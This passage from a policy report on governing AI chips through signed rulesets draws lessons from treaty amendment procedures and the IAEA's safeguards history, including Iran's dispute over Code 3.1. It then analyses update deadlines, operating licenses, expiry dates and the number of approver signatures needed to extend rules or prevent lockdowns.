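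Chip rules would therefore need built-in delays to replace those that slow governments add to treaty changes. Approvers could put a start date in each file, provided the chips had a trustworthy clock. They could also let training runs already under way finish under the old limit. This would follow SOLAS, under which changes to structural requirements normally apply only to ships whose construction begins after the changes take effect.

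Exempting runs that have already begun would give developers a reason to start many small runs just before the deadline and expand them later. An exemption that lasted only three months, or covered only runs that had already used half the old limit, would be harder to exploit. Either condition would need the chips' logs to record when a run began or how much computation it had used by a certain date.

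Exempting an objecting state is harder with chips than with ships. SOLAS can exempt an objector because each state applies the rules to its own ships. A common ruleset for chips would have to identify the objector's chips and apply a different threshold to them wherever they were. Treaties can also put objectors at a disadvantage. Other SOLAS members need not accept the safety certificates of an objector's ships on the disputed matter, and the London Amendment treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

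### Consent and parliamentary control

The main democratic objection to tacit acceptance is that silence is poor evidence of consent. A parliament that ratified a treaty with one set of numbers may never vote on the next set. A minister can let a change pass without defending it in public, and a small government may fail to notice it. This last risk would be serious in an AI agreement, because few governments have the experts to work out what a change in the code would do.

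The US health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the 2024 health amendments threatened the country's right to determine its own health policy. The South Centre called the rejections misguided. The procedure let countries refuse the amendments, and the United States did so by sending a notice. Kennedy and Rubio's objection is stronger against Montreal adjustments and changes to the chemical schedules, which bind states that voted against them.

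Defenders can reply that parliaments consented to the procedure when they ratified the treaty, much as they let ministers issue detailed regulations under domestic laws. Governments also have time to consult their parliaments. Britain used the ten months to review the health amendments and accepted them all, although health department officials led the review. A chip agreement could require each government to present a proposed change to its parliament early in the objection period, but this would do little good if the period were only a few weeks.

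The comparison with ministerial regulations works only if the changes are really technical. Governments achieved much of the CFC phase-out by adjusting numbers, yet it ended a whole class of products. Changing a compute threshold can be just as political. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Cutting the limit in the example rule from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 would prohibit new training runs of either size.

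Parliaments could keep control of such decisions by approving a range for the threshold when they ratify the agreement. If the range ran from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, governments could halve the present threshold by tacit acceptance, but a cut to 3 × 10^24 would need new approval from the parliaments.

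## How the IAEA changed its safeguards rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, start from the accounts that each state keeps of its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find, and leave cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections (IAEA, 2025).

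The IAEA has no general power to impose new safeguards by tacit acceptance. Its *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) explains that a state can join the agency without accepting any inspections, because the authority to inspect comes from a separate agreement with each state. So a rule that adds to a state's duties generally needs that state's consent. Officials and governments have often looked for ways to improve inspections without asking for that consent.

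### The Board of Governors

The Board of Governors approves safeguards agreements and judges whether states comply with them. It has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, where every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts how governments have argued about this division since before the agency existed. India warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board. In 1988 a working group tested six formulas for allocating the seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group broadly agreed on which criteria should count but not on how to weight them. Negotiators who tried to combine computing power, chip production and population into voting weights could easily deadlock over how much each should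 count.

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, each Board member has one vote. Approving the budget takes a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and the Board's own rules require the same majority to appoint a Director General. Most other decisions, including approving a new model agreement and finding that a state has broken its obligations, need only a simple majority. At least 24 members must attend, and abstentions do not count as votes. The Board can also decide, by a simple majority, to require two-thirds for other types of questions in future.

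Board members nevertheless try to agree without voting, which diplomats call the "Vienna spirit". Inspectors need cooperation from the states they visit, and a narrow majority vote cannot secure it. When the Board has changed the safeguards system, its members have usually negotiated until nobody insisted on a vote.

### Eight changes and the consent they needed

The table lists the agency's main rule changes, roughly from those that needed the most consent to those that needed the least. INFCIRC numbers identify the information circulars in which the agency publishes its standard texts.

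| Change | Trigger | Legal basis | Time taken | Present reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Board (1999) | Growing membership | Statute amendment | 22 years to agree, 27 more without taking effect | 70 acceptances, about 120 needed |
| INFCIRC/66 agreements | Trade in reactors and fuel | Agreement with each state | Main text in 1965, extended by 1968 | India, Israel and Pakistan |
| INFCIRC/153 agreements | Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Agreement with each state | About 10 months to draft | About 180 states |
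| Additional Protocol (1997) | Iraq's secret program | Protocol with each state | 6 years | More than 140 states |
| Stricter small quantities protocol (2005) | States exempt from most checks | Board decision, then each state's agreement | Months to approve | Most states with such a protocol |
| Early design information (1992) | Iraq's secret program | Board decision, then each state's agreement | Under a year to approve | Nearly all states with significant nuclear activities |
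| Programme 93+2, part one (1995) | Iraq's secret program | Powers in existing agreements | 2 years | States with INFCIRC/153 agreements |
| State-level concept | Wish to plan inspections for each state as a whole | Secretariat practice | About 10 years before the Board took note | More than 130 states |

### An amendment still waiting after 27 years

Under Article XVIII of the Statute, the General Conference must approve an amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional processes. The amendment then binds every member, including those that never accepted it.

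On 1 October 1999 the Conference agreed to enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. By June 2025 only 68 of the 120 members needed had accepted the change, according to the IAEA (2025). Niger and Senegal have since accepted it (Dutch government treaty database, *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*), which brings the total to 70.

The number of acceptances required also keeps rising, because it is two-thirds of a growing membership. It rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or by about 1.3 a year, while acceptances rose by only one a year between 2017 and 2025. If both trends continued, the amendment would never take effect. A chip agreement could avoid this by counting acceptances only from states that were members on the day of the vote.

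To win agreement, negotiators added a further condition to the amendment. The Board and the Conference must each approve, by 90 percent of those present and voting, a list that assigns every member to one of eight regional areas. The 90 percent requirement reassured Arab states, which had been unwilling to see Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia area before a regional peace, but it also makes a list very hard to adopt. When Mayhew asked diplomats whether a draft list existed, some replied that the existence of one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several.

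Earlier amendments took effect much faster. An enlargement of the agency's Board of Governors agreed in 1961 took two years, and another agreed in 1970 took three. A third, which made room for China, passed in 1984 and took effect in 1990, according to Mayhew, though the agency's fact sheet, *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, gives 1989.

### New agreements, and what inspectors missed in Iraq

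The INFCIRC/66 system covers particular reactors, equipment or fuel, often because the supplier insisted on safeguards as a condition of sale. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee open to all IAEA members began drafting a model agreement for these broader safeguards, INFCIRC/153, in June 1970, and the Board approved it in April 1971. Each state then had to conclude its own version, known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

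After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with sweeping powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium for weapons, partly at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. The IAEA's routine inspections had concentrated on the material and buildings that Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared the rest of its program.

The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved as a model text in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, even where no nuclear material is present. It must also let inspectors visit places outside its declared facilities at short notice. These were new duties, so the Board could not add them to existing agreements by a vote.

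More than 140 states had a protocol in force by 2025, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, did not. States can decline the protocol, including those that most need closer inspection. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021. The Director General's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, concludes that the agency cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear material in Iran unless Iran applies the protocol.

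### What the Board could do with its existing powers

In 1992 the Board responded to Iraq without waiting for new agreements. It changed Code 3.1, which governs when a state must send the agency the design of a new nuclear facility. INFCIRC/153 requires this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. The exact timing appears in the subsidiary arrangements, a technical document that each state agrees with the agency. The 1976 version of Code 3.1 normally allowed a state to wait until 180 days before the first delivery of nuclear material. Because a reactor takes years to build, a state could finish most of the work before sending the agency the design.

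The modified code requires a state to submit preliminary designs as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first. The new timing was a stricter reading of the same phrase in INFCIRC/153, so the Board did not need to amend that document. But the agency had to persuade each state to change its subsidiary arrangements. Iran agreed only in February 2003, 11 years after the Board's decision.

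Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and was planned to take two years, went further by aiming to help inspectors find activities that states had not declared. The secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, divided the proposals into two parts. Part one contained measures that the secretariat thought existing agreements already allowed, such as wiping surfaces at declared sites to collect traces of undeclared work and making some inspections without notice. Part two contained measures that needed new authority, and it became the Additional Protocol.

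In the legal dispute over the purpose of a comprehensive agreement, the secretariat argued that it had to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. One Board member objected that she had found no support for this in the records of the committee that drafted INFCIRC/153. According to the minutes quoted in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), she thought the Board would be introducing new ideas that required amendments or protocols.

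Both sides could cite the text of INFCIRC/153. It gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, which must include material the state has hidden, but its detailed procedures deal almost entirely with declared material. In 1995 the Board accepted the secretariat's broader reading and let part one go ahead. This rejected the objector's view of the agency's purpose, but the decision to negotiate a protocol for part two was a concession that the purpose alone does not give inspectors the right to enter new places.

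Since the 1970s, states with little or no nuclear material have been able to suspend most safeguards procedures by signing a small quantities protocol. Under the protocol's original text, such a state did not have to report what material it had, and the agency could not routinely inspect it to find out. In September 2005 the Board approved a stricter text and decided that states with a nuclear facility, or plans for one, could no longer use the protocol.

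The Board could refuse to approve new protocols on the old terms, but it could not rewrite those already in force. According to the legal adviser's statement, more than 60 states still had the old text in March 2009. Most no longer have it. Saudi Arabia kept the old version until the end of 2024, although it was building a research reactor.

### Changes that needed no vote

The secretariat has most freedom over how it carries out inspections. In the early 2000s it began planning them for each state as a whole, instead of applying the same checklist to every facility of a given type. The agency calls this the state-level concept. Planners consider a state's nuclear industry, its cooperation with the agency and how it might most plausibly obtain material for a bomb, so two identical reactors in different countries can receive different amounts of attention.

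In 2012 a group of states led by Russia, and including Argentina, Brazil and Iran, objected that nobody had asked the Board to approve such a large change, that officials might treat unfriendly states more harshly, and that foreign intelligence could influence the results. The Director General answered in two long reports, in 2013 and 2014, limiting planners to a list of objective factors and stating that the concept created no new duties. In September 2014 the Board took note of the second report, neither approving the concept nor stopping it.

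The objectors had no proposal to vote against, because the secretariat was using inspection rights that states had already granted. They obtained written limits on the secretariat's discretion, but by then the practice was about ten years old, and undoing it would have meant replanning inspections across much of the world.

INFCIRC/153 commits the agency to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material but gives no figures. The secretariat also chose these, and they have hardly changed since the 1970s. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. Each figure is supposed to be roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive. The figures affect how often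 inspectors visit a facility and how closely they check its accounts.

Critics think the figures are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency should cut its figures to about an eighth. Defenders reply that a new weapons program would lose material in processing and could not copy the most efficient designs. This argument explains the difference between 6 kg and 8 kg quite well, but it is weak when a state has obtained a better design.

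The amount of material defined as a significant quantity greatly affects how alarming a stockpile appears. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. If a significant quantity were defined as an eighth of the current amount, the same stockpile would contain about 85.

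Cost and measurement error explain why the figures have lasted better than legal difficulty does, since changing them would not require a treaty amendment. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kg, ten times the present figure of 8 kg. Reducing the figure to 1 kg would require many more inspections and would make the agency's goal at such plants look even harder to meet.

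### Iran and the two versions of Code 3.1

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in a letter of 26 February 2003, six months after an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. On 24 March 2007 the Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran over its enrichment program. The next day an Iranian government spokesman announced on state television that the cabinet had suspended the code, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007) also describes the decision as a reaction to the sanctions.

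In a letter of 29 March, Iran told the agency that it would go back to the 1976 version of the code and its 180 days, because its parliament had not yet ratified the modified code it had accepted in 2003. The following day, the agency asked Iran to reconsider. The Director General's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2007) sets out the agency's position that, under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, neither side can change the subsidiary arrangements alone, and that the agreement contains no procedure for suspending them.

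Iran had applied the code for four years and described its decision as a suspension. This weakened its argument that the code needed ratification before it could bind Iran, because a code that had never bound Iran would not have needed suspending. In Iran's favor, both versions of the code were attempts to define "as early as possible", and the agency had accepted the older one for about two decades.

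Iran had announced a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. The modified version of Code 3.1 required it to send the agency preliminary designs at once, while the old version let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran also refused to let inspectors check the design of a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that the old version did not justify visits so early. The agency replied that Code 3.1 governed when a state had to send designs, not when inspectors could verify them.

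In March 2009 the agency's legal adviser said that Iran had acted inconsistently with its subsidiary arrangements by going back to the old code. But the adviser found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement, because the agreement was broadly worded and the agency had long accepted the old version. A state could therefore follow the wrong version of a rule without clearly breaking the treaty behind it. The adviser did consider Iran's refusal to admit inspectors at Arak inconsistent with the agreement.

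That September, Iran disclosed that it was building another enrichment plant, near Qom, and outside experts debated the same question. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarizes two opposing answers. James Acton treated subsidiary arrangements as binding contracts between the agency and a state, and concluded that Iran's late disclosure violated its obligations. Dan Joyner argued that the arrangements might have no legal force.

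In 2010 the Security Council required Iran to apply the modified code, which gave the obligation a separate legal basis. Iran resumed applying it under the 2015 nuclear deal, which also suspended the Council's earlier resolutions, and stopped again on 23 February 2021. Western governments reimposed those resolutions in 2025 through the deal's "snapback" procedure. Iran rejects the legality of that step (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The parties now disagree about both which Security Council resolutions and which version of Code 3.1 are in force.

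According to the Director General's June 2026 report, Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the modified code. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. The agency canceled its first visit when Israel attacked Iran that June, and a year later it still did not know exactly where the plant was. In November 2026 the agency wrote that it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran had applied the modified code, inspectors would have received preliminary designs when Iran decided to build the plant.

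### The Board and Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained suspected nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran canceled the agreement in November, after the Board demanded information about its uranium. The United States and Israel began further attacks on 28 February 2026.

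The Board has voted on three resolutions since the first attacks:

| Date | Main decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Asks for information on Iran's uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Rejects any unilateral change to or suspension of Iran's agreement | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

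Russia, China and Niger voted against all three. Each vote total is one short of 35. In June, Venezuela's vote was missing because it could not take part, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). The vote figures come from JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, the Board's June resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

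All three decisions passed comfortably under the Board's rules, with 88 percent of the votes cast in favor in September. But if chips had required signatures from two-thirds of the Board's members, or 24 of 35, they would have rejected all three. States that preferred not to take sides could abstain at the Board without blocking a decision, but withholding a signature from the chips would have had the same effect as voting against.

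The Board reported to the Security Council 454 days after its finding of non-compliance. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which proposed the September resolution, argued in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Statute obliged the Board to report, and that the Board had repeatedly deferred this duty to give Iran time. In 2009 the agency's own legal adviser had said that reporting was optional and that a finding of non-compliance did not require any action. The Statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance, which supports the four governments, although the Board's practice supports the adviser.

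Iran's ambassador told the Board that the attacks had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". That argument is somewhat persuasive for bombed buildings, but less so for the 13 declared facilities that the agency says escaped the attacks of June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, though it promised to resume its obligations once conditions allowed.

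The Security Council could order Iran to comply, as it did from 2006 onward. But Russia and China have condemned the Board's report, and either can veto a new resolution. The Board has therefore taken its strongest procedural step without restoring access to any of the bombed sites.

### Installing a rule instead of interpreting one

The Board could change how its inspectors interpreted an agreement, but it could not make Iran's government report early. Approvers of chip rules could come close to forcing compliance, because a chip that has loaded a new ruleset applies it regardless of how the chip's owner interprets the agreement. The Additional Protocol is still not universal after 29 years, while a lower compute threshold could reach every connected chip much sooner, provided the owners install it.

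The IAEA secretariat can easily change its inspection plans, but it can't use them to impose new duties on a state without that state's agreement. Chips would lack this limit, since a settings file that requires three signatures binds an owner as firmly as new firmware that requires five. If states want easy changes to have modest effects, they have to write limits on those changes into the approval rules.

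Chips would also settle part of a dispute like the one over Code 3.1. Remote attestation would show which version of the rules a chip was running, and rollback protection would stop its owner from going back to the old one. Governments could still disagree about whether the new version was legally binding. Suppose approver E signs a lower threshold and later announces that its parliament never ratified the decision. E's chips would keep enforcing the lower threshold until enough approvers signed a new file. A government should therefore finish its domestic procedures before it signs, because it could not suspend the rule afterward as Iran did.

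Rules could still be reinterpreted wherever people apply them. Under the example rule, the chip counts operations the same way every time, but evaluators decide which models pass the safety test. If they became stricter, or tested one country's models more thoroughly than another's, the effective rule would change even though every chip kept the same ruleset. Russia and others challenged this kind of discretion in the state-level concept. Approvers could require a vote on the evaluators' manual, or at least insist on seeing changes before they take effect.

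Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium stockpile because they could no longer reach it. Chips under an enforced ruleset would keep blocking forbidden work after inspectors had left, which is an advantage over cameras and seals. But a government that kept inspectors out for a year and a half could use the time to open the enclosures and attack the guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne doubt that today's enclosures would stop a state, so enforcing the rules would still depend on inspectors being able to visit the chips.

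## Getting deployed chips to adopt new rules, and breaking deadlock

A chip keeps applying its old rules until someone installs the new ruleset, even if that ruleset has all the signatures it needs. Letting owners decide when to install updates, as phone makers do, would not work for an update that lowers a training limit, because the developers it restricts would have the most reason not to install it.

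According to Petrie and Aarne, voluntary installation of updates is enough if chips only prove what they have done. Each proof identifies the ruleset the chip was running, so other members can reject proofs based on old rules. If chips are meant to block forbidden work, members need a way to make owners install updates, or at least to find out which owners have not.

| Method | What happens if an owner ignores an update | What the method needs |
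|---|---|---|
| Voluntary installation | The old rules stay in force on that chip | Willing owners |
| Attestation | The old rules stay in force, but other members can see this | A complete list of chips and a credible threat of retaliation |
| Update lifetime | The chip locks when its ruleset expires | A clock the owner cannot change |
| Operating license with a minimum version | The chip locks when its license runs out | A clock or usage counter, and a steady supply of licenses |

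### Expiry dates and licenses

A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so approvers cannot rely on sending an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard permission that expires as the only reliable remote off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies this idea inside the accelerator, where thousands of small circuits would each disable part of the chip unless they had recently received a license. Blocking messages would then shut the chip down.

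Update lifetimes work similarly. Each ruleset states how long it lasts, and an onboard clock tracks the time. If the owner has not installed a newer ruleset before the current one expires, the chip locks or falls back to a minimal set of permitted uses. The ruleset should expire on a calendar date, because if the countdown began at installation, an owner could keep some chips under old rules for longer by delaying installation on them.

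An operating license is a separate signed file. The think tank CNAS (2024) compares it to the keys that unlock commercial software, and says some commercial hardware already uses such licenses. To enforce updates, a license would also name the oldest ruleset version a chip may run. Suppose version 8 lowers the threshold in the example rule from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and every new license names version 8 as the minimum. A chip still running version 7 will stop when its owner loads a new license or, failing that, when the old license expires.

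Licenses let approvers act sooner. If a danger emerges on day 10 of a ruleset with a 90-day lifetime, an owner can keep using that ruleset for another 80 days. With weekly licenses, the owner has at most seven days. A license contains no new code, so approvers can sign one without another technical review. But someone has to keep issuing licenses, and whoever does so can also withhold them.

Both methods need a reliable measure of time. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* calls for a clock protected by tamper sensors. A counter of the chip's operating cycles is simpler, but an owner could leave chips idle to save up permitted time. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives an example license for 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running continuously at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An owner with a stockpile of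 these licenses could keep using its chips for months after regulators stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. A license that ended on a fixed date would avoid the problem if the chip had a trustworthy clock.

### Reaching chips that are offline

Some operators keep sensitive chips off the internet to prevent theft of data or models. These chips could still receive updates, because a chip checks a file's signatures, not how it arrived. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering licenses on physical media if necessary. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, devices that let data into a facility but physically prevent any from leaving. Dalrymple would use a diode to receive signed broadcasts, so chips could get new policies without giving outsiders a channel for surveillance.

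One-way delivery makes it harder to stop an owner from using the same license twice. In Petrie's 2025 design, each circuit produces a fresh random number, and the issuer signs a license for that number alone. But the chip has to send the number to the issuer, and a diode would block it. The chip could instead keep a permanent count of the licenses it has accepted, for example by burning a microscopic fuse for each one. Petrie estimates that 2,000 fuse bits would cover daily licenses for five years. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare, so their licenses would have to last longer. With 60 bits, a chip could accept one license a month for five years.

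Renewal should also not interrupt ordinary work. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a chip should never have to contact the governing authority before answering a user's request. The chip would instead check a license stored on the device, which the authority would renew separately.

### The advantage of installing late

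Members could rely on attestation instead of expiry dates. Owners would report which ruleset each chip was running, and members would threaten to retaliate against anyone still running an old one. Aarne and Petrie point out that an owner could install the new ruleset, attest to it and then secretly return to the old one.

Rollback protection prevents this, but it also gives owners a reason to install late. Once A installs a lower limit, it cannot go back. E can wait until everyone else has installed the limit and then be the only state still able to train larger models. Under a 90-day lifetime, 10,000 H100s running at peak speed could finish about 15 training runs of 10^25 FLOP before they had to update, or perhaps five at more realistic speeds. If every state foresees this, each may wait for the others until the last day.

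A common start date would remove most of the advantage of installing late. Owners would install the new file in June, but their chips would apply the old limit until 1 July, when the old ruleset expired everywhere. Members could use attestations in June to see who was ready. The drawback is that changes would have to wait until the old ruleset expired. An urgent change would have to start earlier, so it would still favor whoever installed it last.

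Expiry dates would also close a gap in rollback protection. As Petrie's 2024 paper explains, a chip rejects versions older than its own but can still load a version it skipped. A chip on version 5 could load a flawed version 6 even after version 7 had fixed the flaw. If version 6 had an expiry date, it would eventually stop working.

### Three months, one month or ten minutes

Aarne and Petrie's 2025 report keeps the three-month interval that Petrie and colleagues proposed in their 2024 interim report. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the first firmware versions, so that approvers can fix bugs quickly, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. Approvers could shorten the lifetimes again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. Dalrymple argues for ten-minute updates because governments might have to respond to an AI catastrophe.

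The table shows how much computation 10,000 H100s could perform at peak speed before an unwilling owner had to adopt new rules.

| Interval | Renewals in a year | Computation before the old rules expire |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One month | 12 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| One day | 365 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ten minutes | 52,560 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |

Short renewal intervals leave less time for evasion, but a chip that needed a new file every ten minutes would stop whenever its connection failed for longer than that. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a connection or bring in licenses by satellite or on a storage device. Officials could review and sign four rulesets a year, but signing one every ten minutes would require an automated system, whose keys would be easier to misuse.

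Approvers could broadcast an urgent change within ten minutes even if each ruleset lasted a month. Cooperative owners would adopt the change at once, which would help them respond to an accident. But an owner who wanted to evade it could disconnect and use the old rules until they expired, so binding that owner within ten minutes would require an equally short ruleset lifetime.

Fast updates also spread mistakes quickly. If a faulty update stopped chips from loading later updates, approvers could not repair those chips remotely. The interim report leaves recovery from a bad update to further research. Approvers could test each update on a few chips first, but the owners of the remaining chips would then gain the advantage of installing late.

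### When a ruleset expires without agreement

If approvers cannot agree on the next ruleset before the current one expires, every chip locks. A veto over new rules normally leaves the old ones in force, but when the old rules are about to expire, an approver who refuses to sign threatens to shut down every chip.

An approver could use this threat to demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety, such as cheaper chips or an end to sanctions. The threat works best for a state that would lose little by carrying it out, and a state with few chips would lose far less from a lockdown than the United States would. A state that has secretly bypassed its own controls, a case Aarne and Petrie describe, would also gain more from refusing to sign, because it could disable its rivals' chips altogether as well as keep its rivals bound by the rules.

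An early renewal deadline would give users some warning before their chips locked. Petrie and colleagues suggest one for binding commitments, in which owners voluntarily lock their chips into a ruleset for a fixed period. Participants would promise to renew well before a commitment ended, so that others would notice if someone planned to leave. Approvers could likewise promise to sign each new ruleset 30 days before the old one expired. If they failed, users would have a month to prepare, but the chips would still lock when the month ended.

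Lifetime extensions could prevent the lockdown. Aarne and Petrie would require signatures from every approver to adopt a new ruleset, but from only some, perhaps a majority, to extend the current one. If talks failed, the chips would keep working under the old rules. A license that still named the old version as its minimum would have the same effect, so the number of signatures required for a license matters too.

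However, easy extensions make cheating possible. Suppose an extension needs only one signature, and all five approvers sign a new ruleset that lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. E secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset and loads it onto chips in a few data centers that have not installed the new rules. Those chips cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they keep allowing runs of up to 10^25 FLOP.

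### How many signatures an extension should need

Let *n* be the number of approvers and *e* the number who must sign an extension. All *n* must sign a new ruleset.

1. To keep the old rules alive in secret, a group needs *e* signatures on an extension. The smallest group that can do this has *e* members.
2. To force a lockdown, a group must block both the new ruleset and the extension. Any one approver can block the new ruleset.
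3. The blocking share for an extension is *n* − *e* + 1, so this is also the size of the smallest group that can force a lockdown.
4. Adding the two group sizes gives *e* + (*n* − *e* + 1) = *n* + 1.

Requiring one more signature means that a secret extension needs one more colluder and a lockdown needs one fewer, so the total is the same for every value of *e*.

| Approvers | Signatures needed for an extension | Colluders needed to keep old rules alive | Refusals needed to force a lockdown |
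|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

When the number of approvers is odd, a simple majority balances the two risks. With three approvers, any two could still shut everyone down or secretly keep the old rules, while with five it would take three. Adding approvers makes both kinds of abuse harder but also makes unanimous agreement on new rules less likely.

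The result also holds when new rulesets need fewer than *n* signatures, as long as extensions don't need more signatures than new rulesets do. For example, if new rulesets need four of five signatures and extensions need three, two refusals can block a new ruleset, but it takes three to cause a lockdown.

The last column also covers accidents. If an extension needs four of five signatures and two approvers lose their keys, the chips will lock even though nobody has refused to sign.

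A simple majority, combined with other safeguards against secret extensions, is probably better than a higher threshold. The argument for a higher threshold is that a secret extension might produce a dangerous model before anyone noticed, whereas everyone can see who caused a lockdown, and the missing signatures would end it. But members have other ways to detect secret extensions and few other ways to prevent a lockdown.

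### Preventing and detecting double signing

Aarne and Petrie suggest remote attestation as one safeguard against an approver that signs both the new rules and an extension of the old ones. Members could check that every known chip had loaded the new ruleset, and rollback protection would prevent chips from going back to the old one. This check would not cover chips that do not report. A government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit when it had sent them to a secret data center.

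Going by today's records, such a claim could be hard to disprove. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of frontier chips have no known owner. At peak speed, 100,000 missing H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 14 hours. Members could track new chips from the factory onward, which should leave far fewer unaccounted for.

Operating licenses could also help if each one named a single chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying licenses to missing chips, which would let a government rebuild trust if it had really lost them. But this would not stop colluding approvers who could issue the licenses themselves. Requiring more signatures for a license than for an extension would make secret use harder, but fewer refusals would then be enough to force a lockdown.

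The signing devices that Aarne and Petrie propose, which put a serial number on every order, could also refuse to sign an extension that conflicted with a ruleset they had already signed. One difficulty is that the approver would hold the device and would have to defeat only one enclosure instead of thousands.

Petrie's 2025 paper recommends keeping several backup keys in different places, because chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every key that could sign licenses. But a device holding a backup key could sign an order that conflicted with one from the main device. To prevent this, the devices would need a shared record of everything they had signed, and would have to stop signing whenever they could not reach it.

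Even an extension made in good faith can let chip owners delay adopting new rules. Suppose three of the five approvers extend the old ruleset by 90 days while talks continue, and all five agree on a new one a week later. An owner could use the extension to keep the old rules for another 83 days. Shorter extensions of perhaps two weeks would reduce this problem, though the approvers might have to sign several in a row.

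### A veto over continued operation

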